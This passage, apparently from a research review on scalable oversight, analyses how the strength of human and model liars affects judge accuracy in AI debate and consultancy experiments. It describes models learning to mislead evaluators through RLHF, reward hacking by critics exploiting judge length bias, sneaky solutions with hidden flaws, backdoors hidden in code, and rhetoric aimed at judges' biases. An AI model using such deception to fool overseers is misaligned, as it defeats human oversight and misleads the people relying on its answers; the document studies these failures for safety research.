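When both sides improve, debate's lead grows from 10 points to 23. When only the liars improve, the lead shrinks, and it disappears once they are about 1.3 units better. Beyond that point consultancy does better, because every debate contains a liar but only half the consultancies do. So debate would still beat consultancy if the liars were moderately better, but the 84% accuracy figure would no longer hold.

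Weak liars can inflate debate's accuracy, but they can also hide its benefit over consultancy. The comparison is less reliable if the liars are weak in only one of the protocols. With GPT-4, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, which suggests that debate doesn't help. But GPT-4 lied so poorly as a consultant that accuracy in consultancy was unusually high. If its lies had succeeded as often as people's did, and judges had still accepted 74% of its true answers, accuracy in consultancy would have been 67%, 11 points below debate. Michael and colleagues offer much the same explanation for finding no difference.

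### Rating the adversaries

Researchers can test liars of different strengths and look for a trend, rather than guess how much better a liar could be. Engels and colleagues did this with language models in four games. They matched every model as overseer against every model as adversary, and used the win rates to give each model one Elo rating for overseeing and another for defeating oversight. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ability, measured by scores from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on people's votes.

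They expected each curve to have three parts. Below some minimum ability, a model can't play the game, so small improvements make no difference. Above that minimum, the rating rises steadily until the model has mastered the game, after which further ability doesn't raise it. A flat curve could therefore mean either that the adversaries have reached their limit or that none of them is yet good enough to start improving.

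In a game called Backdoor Code, the adversary hides harmful behaviour in a program and the overseer inspects it. Adversaries' ratings rose with general ability much faster than overseers' did, because more capable models were more likely to produce a backdoor that worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker models.

In debate, judges' ratings rose with ability while debaters' ratings stayed flat. Engels and colleagues find this promising for oversight because it suggests that a specialised judge could cope with extremely persuasive debaters. But they rate the debaters together as the adversary, so a more capable model strengthens both the honest and the dishonest side. In the debate formula, $h'$ and $d'$ then rise together and cancel out. Engels and colleagues say the flat ratings are expected because debate is adversarial. These ratings don't show how a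 judge would fare if the liar improved and the honest debater did not, which is the case that matters when people lie less well than they tell the truth.

Engels and colleagues state which adversary each result refers to. They estimate that oversight of a system 400 Elo points ahead of its overseer in general ability would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate and 10.0% in Backdoor Code, even with the best number of intermediate models to help.

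### Luck in the choice of liars

A study may also recruit unusually good or bad liars by chance. If people's scores vary with standard deviation $\sigma_s$ across $n_s$ senders and $\sigma_j$ across $n_j$ judges, the resulting standard error in average accuracy is roughly

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_s^2}{n_s} + \frac{\sigma_j^2}{n_j}}$$

The median lie-detection experiment had 16 senders and about 41 judges. With the standard deviations that Levine, Daiku and Masip found, 8 points across senders and 3 across judges, the senders contribute 2.0 points of error and the judges about 0.5. Doubling the number of judges leaves the total at about 2.0 points, while doubling the number of senders lowers it to 1.5. (Chance in the individual verdicts adds to this in either case.)

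The spread among people who defend false answers against evidence is unknown. If it were 16 points, a group the size of Parrish and colleagues' original 14 writers would contribute an error of 4.3 points. Judges may differ more in oversight studies too. The two best judges in the university debates decided 36 debates between them and were right in all of them. Judges with a true accuracy of 84% would do that about once in 500 attempts. Luck is more likely than that figure suggests, because these two were picked out afterwards as the best of the group, but some judges may well have been better than others.

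This problem is extreme when the liar is a model. The quiz had 354 human persuaders but only one Claude model. Claude's 354 conversations measure quite precisely how that model did with those instructions, but they give little information about how another model, or the same model with a different prompt, would have done.

### The average liar and the best one

Even a perfect estimate of the average liar's success would be the wrong number for some purposes. Suppose eight of ten consultants succeed with 30% of their lies and the other two with 80%. The average is 40%, as in the real consultancies. If judges accept 88% of true answers, their accuracy is 74% overall but only 54% against the two best liars.

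Average accuracy is the right figure for predicting how well judges would do against similar people, but Irving and colleagues' argument for debate has to hold against the best liar. Training is also likely to move a model away from average performance. If a method of lying succeeds, training can reinforce it until the model uses it whenever it can. Among ten human consultants, perhaps only the two who thought of the method would use it.

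Small groups often contain no exceptional liars. If one person in 20 were an exceptional liar, a random group of 14 would include none 49% of the time. Researchers would need about 45 people for a 90% chance of including at least one.

Such a person is also hard to recognise. The 19 participants in the university study had about eight dishonest debates each, on average. Someone whose true success rate was 16% would have a 12% chance of winning three or more out of eight, so if all 19 had that rate, about two would do so by luck. To find the best liars, researchers would have to pick the promising ones and then test them again on new questions.

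Some questions may also be more vulnerable to lies than others. An accuracy of 84% could mean that a lie has a 16% chance of succeeding on any question, or that lies always work on 16 questions out of 100 and never on the rest. Under random assignment, the expected accuracy is the same in both cases. But in the second case, a model that knew which 16 questions were vulnerable and could choose when to lie could lie only on those and deceive the judge every time.

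### Mistakes that judges share

A lie can fool nearly every judge only if the judges tend to make the same mistake. The post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* treats such systematic error as a separate problem from random error, which an overseer can remove by asking for enough judgments. In *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, Voudouris (2026) argues that debaters can exploit systematic errors by steering the argument towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes juries of several human judges as a partial remedy.

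If each juror has a 70% chance of being right and they err independently, a majority of seven will be right 87% of the time. But if a shared bias lowers each juror's chance to 40% on some type of question, the majority will be right only 29% of the time. Voudouris therefore expects juries to help only when jurors' errors are relatively uncorrelated, and warns that juries can amplify shared biases.

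Juries helped only a little when Carro and colleagues combined the verdicts of small groups of people who had read a debate. Individuals in the same data were right 61.3% of the time after the debate, compared with 62.5% for majority voting and 65.3% for voting weighted by confidence. This may be because group members made the same mistakes, or because the groups were too small.

Debaters can also provoke such mistakes on purpose. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetoric aimed at common biases moved human judges towards the side that used it, whether or not that side was right. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision and argue that researchers have paid too little attention to how people make these judgements.

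Recruited liars may know a story well but know little about the judge's biases, so they would exploit those biases mostly by accident. On a question where judges share a strong bias towards the false answer, $a$ in the debate formula may be negative, which means an honest debater would usually lose to an equally skilled liar. The study could still report high accuracy on that question if none of the recruits happened to use an argument that triggered the bias.

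## Oversight experiments in which models did the lying

In 2023, students lied better than GPT-4. By early 2024, other researchers had built model debaters that could defend a false answer for three rounds, and most oversight experiments since have used models as adversaries. Researchers can also generate many versions of a lie with a model and keep the best one, which is impractical with people.

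### Choosing the best of sixteen arguments

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models argue about the same kind of science-fiction stories that Michael and colleagues used. Quotations were again verified, and the judge again could not read the story. Debates lasted three rounds, and each debater could write up to 150 words per round. Consultants had 300 words per round, so judges read about as much in both formats.

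The main adversary was OpenAI's GPT-4-Turbo with *best-of-N sampling*. For each turn, the model wrote 16 arguments. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which could not see the story, then read each one beside a dummy reply and estimated how likely a judge would be to accept the argument. The argument with the highest estimate went into the debate. The honest debater's arguments went through the same selection.

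Selecting from 16 arguments is a small version of the search for better lies that earlier studies lacked. The selecting model's estimates varied more between the liars' arguments than between the honest debaters', so the liars had more weak arguments to discard. The search was limited to what one model wrote. Going from 16 arguments to 32 brought no gain, but the researchers had also changed a setting that makes the arguments more varied, and that change may have hurt their quality.

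Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people as judges and kept 21, chosen for agreeing with one another and explaining their decisions well. These judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. The table compares their accuracy with that of model judges.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Human judges who could question the debaters between rounds were as accurate as those who only read the finished transcript. Combining several people's verdicts, six per question and weighted by confidence, raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%. So most mistakes on these questions were not shared by every judge.

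Khan and colleagues read all 161 sessions in which a human judge chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the failed consultancies, the judge had been unable to get key evidence out of a consultant arguing for the false answer. Out of 100 consultancies, about 50 contain a lie and 22 end in a mistake. At least 16 of those 22 mistakes (74%) were successful lies, and at most all 22 were, so the models' lies succeeded roughly 33% to 44% of the time. Human consultants had a similar success rate, 40%, when lying about the same kind of story.

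In 67% of the debates that the liar won, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have settled the matter. This was the most common problem, and Khan and colleagues conclude that the debaters, not the judges, limited accuracy. But their review, like the similar one by Michael and colleagues, covers only debates that the liar won, so it can't show how many others a better liar would have won.

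Models that had to defend a wrong answer also sometimes conceded. If they conceded every time, judges would be 100% accurate without having to detect any lies. Khan and colleagues made concessions rarer by using the most tempting wrong answer to each question. But rewording part of the consultant's instructions was enough to cause concessions on an extra 3% of the questions.

### Skill helps the truth in debate and the lie in consultancy

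Khan and colleagues also tested how judges' accuracy changes as debaters improve. They ran a tournament between 20 debaters, built from four models with different amounts of selection, and gave each debater one Elo rating for defending right answers and another for defending wrong ones. Debaters were more persuasive when they were right, and this advantage was larger for the more persuasive debaters. So when two copies of the same model debated each other, the judge was more accurate if the model was more persuasive.

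In consultancy, by contrast, judges were least accurate with the most persuasive consultants, because selection improved the false arguments more than the true ones. In the earlier formulas, $s$ rose faster than $h$ in consultancy, while in debate the advantage of truth, $a$, grew as both sides improved. Michael and colleagues had predicted both results after comparing only two levels of skill, and here the trends held across many.

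A smaller test with human judges had a similar result for debate. Two weaker debaters, built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5, were much less persuasive as consultants than GPT-4-Turbo, and judges were less accurate when these models debated. So replacing strong debaters with weak ones can lower the measured accuracy, even though the liar is now less persuasive.

Verified quotations seem to be a large part of the reason. When Khan and colleagues reran the experiment with model judges and removed the quotations, accuracy fell in both debate and consultancy. Accuracy was higher with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together. Free argument let the liar invent a different story, and quotations made that harder. Khan and colleagues therefore restrict their conclusions to settings where debaters can show the judge verified evidence.

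In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) tested debate on a wider range of questions, using nine tasks that included mathematics, programming, logic and questions about images. Gemini Pro 1.5 was the debater, and models of equal or lesser ability were the judges. Debate beat consultancy on every task, but Kenton and colleagues point out that consultancy is easy to beat because the only adviser is wrong half the time. Compared with a judge answering alone, which is a harder test, debate clearly helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see, but it made little or no difference on the other tasks.

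Stronger debaters again raised judge accuracy, though by less than in Khan and colleagues' experiment, and choosing the best of several arguments had hardly any effect. It is hard to know how far these results apply to human judges, because the judges were all models. Kenton and colleagues suspect that training had prepared the models to answer questions directly, not to weigh two arguments.

In another version of the experiment, the consultant chose which answer to defend. A consultant that chose the wrong answer was usually mistaken rather than lying, but the judges believed it as often as one that chose the right answer. Adding an opponent made the judges much more accurate when the consultant had chosen the wrong answer. When the consultant had chosen the right answer, the opponent had to argue for a falsehood, which made the judges only slightly less accurate.

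In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) did not force any model to lie. One model proposed a solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic could agree or disagree with it. With model judges, debate improved the verdicts for three of five pairings of models, mainly because judges approved fewer wrong solutions. It helped only where the critic was better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution and the judge checked the critic's claims. This design is useful for measuring how well a critic catches honest errors, but it has no adversary whose skill could inflate the result.

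### What models learn when persuasion is rewarded

Selecting from 16 arguments can only find lies that the model already tends to write, whereas training can change what it writes. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a model by having it debate itself about stories, assigning it the wrong answer half the time. Judges became more accurate. Practice on both sides seems to have helped the honest debater more than the liar, much as selection had.

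Training without an opponent had a worse result. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen and colleagues (2024) trained models to earn approval for their answers to questions and programming problems. After this training, human evaluators accepted wrong answers more often. The researchers then trained a model by rewarding it only for right answers or for programs that passed every test. This model became more accurate, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. On the questions, it had learned to answer correctly but not to explain its answers, so evaluators often said they were unsure.

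The comparison suggests that the misleading behaviour came from what the reward paid for and not from training in general.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether an opponent can prevent this. *Reward hacking* is when a model learns to exploit errors in how it is scored, and RLAIF is RLHF with an AI model in place of the human raters. A Gemini model solved mathematics problems, and a weaker model decided whether each solution was right. When the solver trained alone, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to get wrong solutions approved. When a second copy of the model criticised each solution, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critic, and stayed near its peak for much longer.

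In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms and won on almost every problem because the judge favoured long texts. Most of the solutions were probably right, since the solver began with an accuracy not far below 66%, so the critic must have been persuading the judge to reject correct answers. A limit of 150 words or fewer stopped this. The critic had learned through training to lie successfully by exploiting a weakness in the judge that had nothing to do with mathematics.

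### A single adviser on real-world questions

Judges seldom have opinions about a science-fiction story they haven't read, so *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used a subject on which people disagree strongly. The researchers collected 121 factual claims about COVID-19, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer bacteria and viruses than surgical ones. GPT-4o argued about the claims and could cite reference material. The researchers picked 68 judges from 650 candidates. Half of the judges had mainstream views of the pandemic and half had sceptical ones. Each judge gave an answer before and after every session.

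Across 448 consultancies, accuracy barely changed, from 61.4% before to 60.0% after, because two large effects nearly cancelled out. The next table shows each effect by adding up Rahman and colleagues' results separately for judges who initially agreed with the consultant and judges who initially disagreed.

| GPT-4o argued for | Sessions | Judges right before | Judges right after |
|---|---|---|---|
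| The true answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The false answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

Judges accepted 63% of the false answers, up from the 39% they had believed at the start and more than the 50% expected from random guessing. GPT-4o moved them by 22 points when it told the truth and by 24 when it lied, so it was about equally persuasive in both cases.

Judges with mainstream views were easier to mislead than sceptics. They accepted 71% of the false answers and 86% of the true ones, while the sceptics accepted 53% and 82%. Being broadly right about the pandemic evidently didn't protect them from false claims about its details. This may be because people with mainstream views are more willing to believe an adviser who cites scientific sources, but the experiment didn't test this.

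Carro and colleagues also found no benefit on questions about obscure science, with the newer Claude Opus 4.5 as the consultant. Of 80 judges, 51.3% were right before the consultation and 48.8% after it. About as many changed from a right answer to a wrong one (22.5%) as the reverse (20%). Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Among people who read a debate instead, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68, and accuracy improved.

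The result for consultancy holds across three quite different tasks. A judge with a single adviser who may be lying is often misled, whether the adviser is a student, GPT-4-Turbo or GPT-4o. After talking with Opus 4.5, judges were more confident but no more accurate.

### Debates with nothing to look up

On the COVID-19 claims, debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, so the liar still won about 30% of the time, even against an opponent who could cite sources. Accuracy rose by about seven points in both groups of judges.

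The debates that Carro and colleagues staged gave judges less evidence. Neither side had a text to quote from, each turn was at most 100 words, and the instructions forbade participants to consult outside sources. One question concerned American policy on supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The United States banned them, which hurt an existing market. The honest debater pointed out that Concorde had entered commercial service in 1976. The other debater claimed that the government had funded research into supersonic flight and found it unworkable, and added, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." Anyone who remembers Concorde can dismiss this immediately, but a reader who has never heard of it sees two confident accounts and can't check either.

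Debate raised these judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Of the 92 people who read a debate and then answered the same question again, 19 changed from wrong to right and four from right to wrong. Accuracy rose most, from 20.0% to 44.4%, among those who had started with a false general belief, for example that supersonic aircraft had never been developed. More than half of that group still answered wrongly after the debate.

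Fifty-three of the 92 judges were right, which is only a little better than guessing. Coin tosses would do at least as well about one time in eleven. Another 232 people read debates and answered before discussing them in groups. Including their answers, 190 of 324 judges were right, or 59%, which is clearly better than chance. But judges still accepted Claude Opus 4.5's false statement in about 41% of debates, compared with 16% for the university debaters.

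Model judges were not a reliable substitute for people in this experiment. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. These models probably knew many of the facts already, so debate had less room to improve their accuracy and more room to reduce it.

### Rhetoric, speaking order and the choice of story

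Liars did better still in the debates that Gefei Liu and colleagues generated from four detective puzzles. One debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and neither could invent facts. The 369 judges, who saw only the debate, were right about 52% of the time, barely above chance.

In most of these debates, one side, sometimes the honest one and sometimes the liar, used rhetoric designed to exploit a common bias. This rhetoric moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used it, with an uncertainty range of 2.9 to 14.2. The researchers had chosen the debates for their potential to sway a judge, so ordinary rhetoric might do less. The manipulation doesn't explain why accuracy was so low, because accuracy was about 51% in the 72 judgments of debates without any.

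A more likely reason is that the false answers were unusually convincing. Gefei Liu and colleagues picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original puzzle had most often thought guilty. The puzzles are meant to mislead people, and their writers had already planted clues pointing to the wrong suspect, so some of the liars' success was due to those writers.

Only about 30% of judges correctly named the side that was using manipulation. Those judges sided with it 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. A general sense of being manipulated was of little use, since judges reported biased arguing in 55% of the manipulated debates and 49% of the debates without manipulation. Experience of judging debates didn't reliably protect them, and the most confident judges were right less than half the time.

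Speaking order appeared to matter more than rhetoric. Judges were right 63% of the time when the honest side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Without manipulation, the figures were 75% and 32%. A difference that large would outweigh most measured differences between liars.

This comparison can't separate the effect of speaking order from differences between the stories, because each story kept the same order in all of its versions. The honest side went first in two stories and second in the other two, so each percentage describes only two stories. The stories also differed a lot in difficulty. Among judges who explained their choice, accuracy was 72% on the easiest and 29% on the hardest. If the two stories in which the honest side spoke first happened to be easier, that could account for much of the gap. Carro and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of theirs in which judges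 favoured the *second* speaker. Measuring the effect properly would require presenting the same story in both orders.

An experimenter can avoid the issue by having both debaters write at the same time, as Michael and colleagues, Khan and colleagues, and Carro and colleagues did. The effect of the story is harder to avoid. Accuracy ranged from 29% to 72% across four puzzles of the same kind, with the same sort of debaters and judges, so the results of an experiment with few questions may depend more on the questions than on the liar.

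### Model liars beside human ones

The table sets the main results with human judges side by side.

| Study | Adversary | What the judge could rely on | Accuracy in debate | Accuracy in consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | Verified quotations | 84% | 74% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo, best of 16 | Verified quotations | 88% | 78% |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | Cited references | 70% | 60% |
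| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | Arguments alone | 58% | 49% |
| Gefei Liu and colleagues | Language models | Arguments alone | 52% | – |

Accuracy was 84% when people did the lying and 58% when Claude Opus 4.5 did, but the evidence available to the judge also differs between those rows of the table. When Khan and colleagues took away the verified quotations, accuracy fell even though the liar was the same model as before. Some of the 26-point difference must therefore come from the change in evidence, and these studies don't show how much. The difference can't be used to measure how far weak human liars had inflated accuracy.

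The judges' accuracy before debate also differed. From the question alone, Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time, those judging COVID-19 claims 63%, and those judging obscure science 41%, because the last study was designed so that about half of its judges held a false general belief. Debate raised accuracy by 28, seven and 16 percentage points, respectively. By this measure, judges benefited least with GPT-4o, not the newer Opus 4.5.

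The judges also differed in skill. Those in the university study practised for months and reviewed their mistakes together, and Khan and colleagues trained and tested theirs. Most of the people who read about Concorde or the detective puzzles were online workers who judged a single debate.

In all the debates with model adversaries that human judges saw, a model replaced the honest debater as well as the liar. The same model argued both sides, apart from any differences in instructions. If a model argues for the truth less well than a student does, judges' accuracy will fall even if the model lies no better than a student.

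The first two rows come closest to a fair comparison, because both studies used the same stories and the same kind of evidence. In both formats, judges were four points more accurate when the arguer was a model choosing from 16 arguments than when people argued. The difference is small enough to be chance, since the university study had only 154 debates between people. It may also come from the questions, because Khan and colleagues kept only those that every careful reader had answered correctly and found unambiguous, whereas some of the questions in the university study had doubtful answers.

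When the judge can see verified quotations from a short story, replacing the human liars with GPT-4-Turbo gives no sign that they had inflated the result. The false answers may have been very hard to defend, or the students and GPT-4-Turbo may have fallen short of the best possible liar by about the same amount. The later experiments with human judges used other material, so they can't show whether Claude Opus 4.5 would come up with lies about those stories that the students and GPT-4-Turbo missed.

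## Whether model-generated liars are strong enough, and how to check

An experimenter who uses a model as the adversary no longer depends on who happened to apply, but still needs to know whether the model is lying as well as it can. Researchers call getting a model to perform at its best *elicitation*. Lying is difficult to elicit because developers train their models not to do it.

The case for debate also depends on strong opponents. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025), for example, relies on training to bring both debaters close to their best possible strategies. A model that is only prompted to lie, with no practice and no reward for succeeding, may be far from its best strategy.

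### Refusing to lie, or hardly trying

Costello and colleagues told four recent models to argue for conspiracy theories. Three of them did so in 88% to 97% of conversations, but GPT-5.2 did so in only 21%. It declined outright in 16% and argued against the theory in most of the rest. A researcher who looked only at the average change in belief might have concluded that people resist AI lies very well, even though in most conversations GPT-5.2 hadn't argued for the theory.

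Refusals are easy to find if someone looks for them. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and Godbout, 2025) proposes measuring whether a model attempts to persuade, separately from whether it succeeds, by having a second model read and classify the conversation. Costello and colleagues used this method and report that its classifications matched those of human coders 84% of the time. They applied it only to the model's first substantive message, so a debater that argued well in the first round and conceded in the third would count as having tried.

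Half-hearted arguing is harder to detect. In the conspiracy experiments, the ordinary GPT-4o and the version without safeguards both attempted persuasion in 97% of conversations and were about equally effective, so the safeguards weren't limiting the ordinary model much. But the retraining that removed them only stopped the model from refusing and didn't reward it for changing anyone's mind, so the comparison tests willingness to persuade more than skill.

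Khan and colleagues suspect that models start out good at defending right answers and poor at defending wrong ones because of how developers train them. That would explain why choosing the best of several arguments helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones. If they are right, a consultant that writes only one argument lies less convincingly than the same model could.

### Arguing against its own beliefs

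A model that has to defend a false answer usually believes the opposing answer. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this is a handicap, using moral dilemmas and contested questions such as whether artificial general intelligence threatens humanity. Four models answered each question five times, and then again when it was reworded. The researchers kept the 145 of 300 questions that all four answered consistently, and treated those answers as the models' beliefs. The models then debated one another on both sides of every question, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. All four had higher Elo ratings when they defended what they believed, and they also won more often on that side as consultants.

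If the same is true of questions with a right answer, model liars are weaker than they would be if they believed their own case, which inflates the judge's accuracy. But the experiment can't separate the effect of a model's conviction from the effect of its position's strength. On an easy dilemma, most models will believe the answer that is easier to defend, and the judge probably believes it too. On average, 78% to 86% of the judge's verdicts on a question favoured the same side, whichever model argued for it.

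Another result makes lack of effort a less likely explanation. Carro and colleagues had GPT-5 compare arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief. GPT-5 tended to rate the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant, and as citing more evidence. The models apparently did make an effort when arguing for the side they disbelieved, even though they lost more often on that side.

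### What a prompt leaves out

In the British experiments on political opinions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the best prompt moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a bare instruction to be as persuasive as possible. They also had a model pick the most promising of at least 12 replies at each turn. This added 2.3 points for two open models but only about 0.6 for commercial ones, perhaps because the commercial models' replies were too similar. Two releases of GPT-4o, less than eight months apart, differed by 3.5 points, so the developer's changes to the model made more difference than the experimenters' selection of replies.

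Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, went further and trained a model to lie. The model wrote solutions to school mathematics problems in either a "helpful" or a "sneaky" role. In the sneaky role, it earned a reward for wrong solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, scored as convincing. The researchers then trained a new verifier on the solutions that had fooled the old one, and repeated both steps for several rounds.

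Early sneaky solutions often had several obvious mistakes. Later ones were mostly sound, with a single subtle flaw, such as translating a sentence of the problem into the wrong equation. By the end of each of the first few rounds, the verifier found the wrong solutions at least as convincing as the right ones, though the model needed more training each round to reach that point. A study that stopped training after the first few steps would have found the model to be a much weaker liar.

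A prompted liar may also be a poor guide to what a trained one would do. Kenton and colleagues instructed some of their models to behave badly and then trained them on mathematics. The rewards overrode the instructions, and accuracy rose. Kenton and colleagues also cite Wells and colleagues (2026), whose critic was not told to raise spurious objections but learned during training to win with them.

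### Lies on instruction and lies by choice

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, doubt that a model following an instruction to lie is deceiving anyone in the sense that matters most for safety. That sense is *strategic deception*, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve a goal. A poker player who bluffs is deceiving strategically and would play differently against a different opponent, whereas an opossum that plays dead is only reacting to a threat. A model that researchers have trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice is probably more like the opossum.

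A model may also treat the scenario as fiction. In one test, the model plays a secret service agent who has to hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded by writing a scene in which it snapped to attention and felt adrenaline in its veins. When Smith and colleagues asked it to guess the job of whoever wrote such a prompt, it very often said AI researcher.

In another test, the prompt said that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and told the model to reply with a single letter. Gemma 3 often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it did this to disrupt the user's plan. Anyone trying to fool the user would have left out the explanation, although Smith and colleagues allow that Gemma may have been trying to deceive and done it badly.

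This matters less for an oversight study than for the detectors that Smith and colleagues have in mind, some of which examine a model's internal workings. A judge sees only the text, and a false argument can mislead whether or not its writer was playing a part. Michael and colleagues assigned wrong answers to their consultants to elicit openly a kind of dishonesty that RLHF might produce without anyone noticing. Among people, too, choosing to lie made little difference to how convincing the lie was.

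An assigned liar can't choose to lie only when it expects the judge to believe it. In the debates on moral questions, Carro and colleagues described a judge who was likely to disagree with the models, then let the models choose a side. The models often switched to the judge's side, which they rarely did without the description. Experimenters could use this ability by letting the adversary choose, say, 20 questions out of 100 on which to lie. They could also change the description of the judge to test whether the adversary changes its lie in response.

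### Liars tuned to the wrong judge

Researchers usually train a liar against a model judge, because training takes more verdicts than people can practically supply. But different lies may fool people. The debates that Claude Opus 4.5 produced for Carro and colleagues raised human judges' accuracy by 16 points, but lowered that of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, from 72% to 48%. Testing the liar only on Gemma would have made it seem far more dangerous to people than it was. Testing on a model judge could also understate the danger, if the model detects the lies that work best on people.

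There is some evidence that skill at fooling small verifiers carries over to fooling people. In the experiment by Kirchner and colleagues, the sneaky solutions also became harder for people to spot from round to round, although the model had trained only against such verifiers. But the people had little time and still caught a fairly high share of the errors, and Kirchner and colleagues describe this part as a pilot with design flaws. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided relying on this carry-over by training their selecting model on how people's opinions had changed, which took 56,283 conversations.

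### A style that readers recognise

Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked people to judge whether articles were written by humans or models. Half of the 300 articles came from American newspapers and magazines, and models wrote the other half. Five of the readers often used language models for writing, and their majority verdict was wrong about one article. Four readers without that experience judged the first 60 articles. They flagged 57% of the models' articles and 52% of the human ones as model-written, so they were close to guessing.

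The experienced readers noticed words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structure, and vaguely optimistic endings. Paraphrasing the articles or prompting the model to sound more human barely changed the majority verdict. Individual readers were less reliable, and one of the five readers identified only five of the 60 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro.

If a person tells the truth in a debate and a model lies, a judge who recognises the model's writing and learns who has which role can be right every time without following the arguments. Recognising the writing doesn't help the judge find the false side if the same model argues both.

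A model that plays both roles can also develop a different style for each. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that this happened when they tried another way of rewarding their model, and that a verifier could then separate helpful from sneaky solutions without learning to check the mathematics. Experimenters can test for a difference in style by blanking out the names and facts in each argument and asking readers to pick the liar. If readers do better than chance, the style is helping them.

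### Checking one study

Suppose a company wants to know whether customers can safely rely on a model's advice about insurance contracts. In 400 consultations, the model defends a reading of a clause to judges who can't see the whole contract. The reading is true in 200 consultations and false in the other 200. Judges are right 80% of the time. The table shows what further checks might find. The numbers are invented, and the last column assumes that judges keep accepting 75% of the true readings, as they did in the original study.

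| Which lies | False readings accepted | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's dishonest consultations | 15% | 80% |
| Only those in which it argued for the false reading | 20% | 77.5% |
| Same model, best of 16 arguments | 28% | 73.5% |
| Paid claims lawyers | 35% | 70% |
| Model trained against a model judge | 38% | 68.5% |
| Trained model after feedback and two revisions | 45% | 65% |
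| Best lie found for each question, with new judges | 52% | 61.5% |

Reporting judges' accuracy separately for honest and dishonest answers takes no extra work. Here judges were right 75% of the time when the model was honest and 85% when it lied. People rarely find lies easier to recognise than truths, so this pattern suggests that the model is a weak liar. GPT-4 produced the same pattern in 2023. Separate figures also show when a judge gives nearly everything the same verdict. A single average would have hidden Elasky and colleagues' finding that, where a critic helped, judges' approval rate for wrong solutions fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while their rejection rate for right ones hardly changed.

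The company then reads the transcripts. In 60 of the 200 dishonest consultations, the model conceded or defended the true reading. Judges accepted the false reading in only two of those 60, compared with 28 of the other 140. Dropping the 60 may overstate the model's skill, because it may have conceded where the lie was hardest to defend. Repeating them with a model that complies would be better.

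Next, the company pays lawyers who handle insurance claims to defend the same 200 false readings, with a bonus for each judge they convince. The readings have to be the same because some are much easier to defend than others. The lawyers succeed 70 times, so the company could have found a better liar than the model. If the lawyers had done worse than the model, that would have proved less, since both might be poor liars.

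Plotting accuracy against the adversary's skill shows whether the results are still changing as the adversary improves. Khan and colleagues did this for consultancy and found that accuracy fell as consultants won more often. Accuracy must approach 50% as the consultant's win rate approaches 100%, because consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time. In the invented study, the model's success rises from 20% to 28% with selection and to 38% with training, with no sign of levelling off, so a still better liar might do more damage. In debate, accuracy rose with skill when both sides improved, so a study of debate should also plot accuracy when only the liar improves.

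Giving a liar feedback and repeated attempts tests how much it can learn. The company shows the trained model which judges it fooled and why the others rejected its argument. The model revises each lie twice, facing different judges each time, and its success rate rises from 38% to 44% and then 45%. The small second gain suggests that more revision of this kind would help little, but a completely different kind of lie might still work better.

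Finally, the company collects the most successful lie for each question from all the lawyers and several different models. These lies fooled 70% of the judges who first saw them, but they fool only 52% of new judges, because some were picked after succeeding by luck. New judges are also a better test because they haven't learned to distrust a particular adversary, as people did during the quiz, and because no liar has been able to study them.

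Judges are therefore right about 62% of the time against the best lies found, not 80%. Honest advisers should get the same feedback and selection before anyone treats 62% as the final figure. If that help raised the share of true readings that judges accept from 75% to 85%, accuracy would be 66.5%. Judges who meet better liars may also start to doubt honest advisers, so the company has to measure that share again instead of assuming it is still 75%.

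### What people can still add

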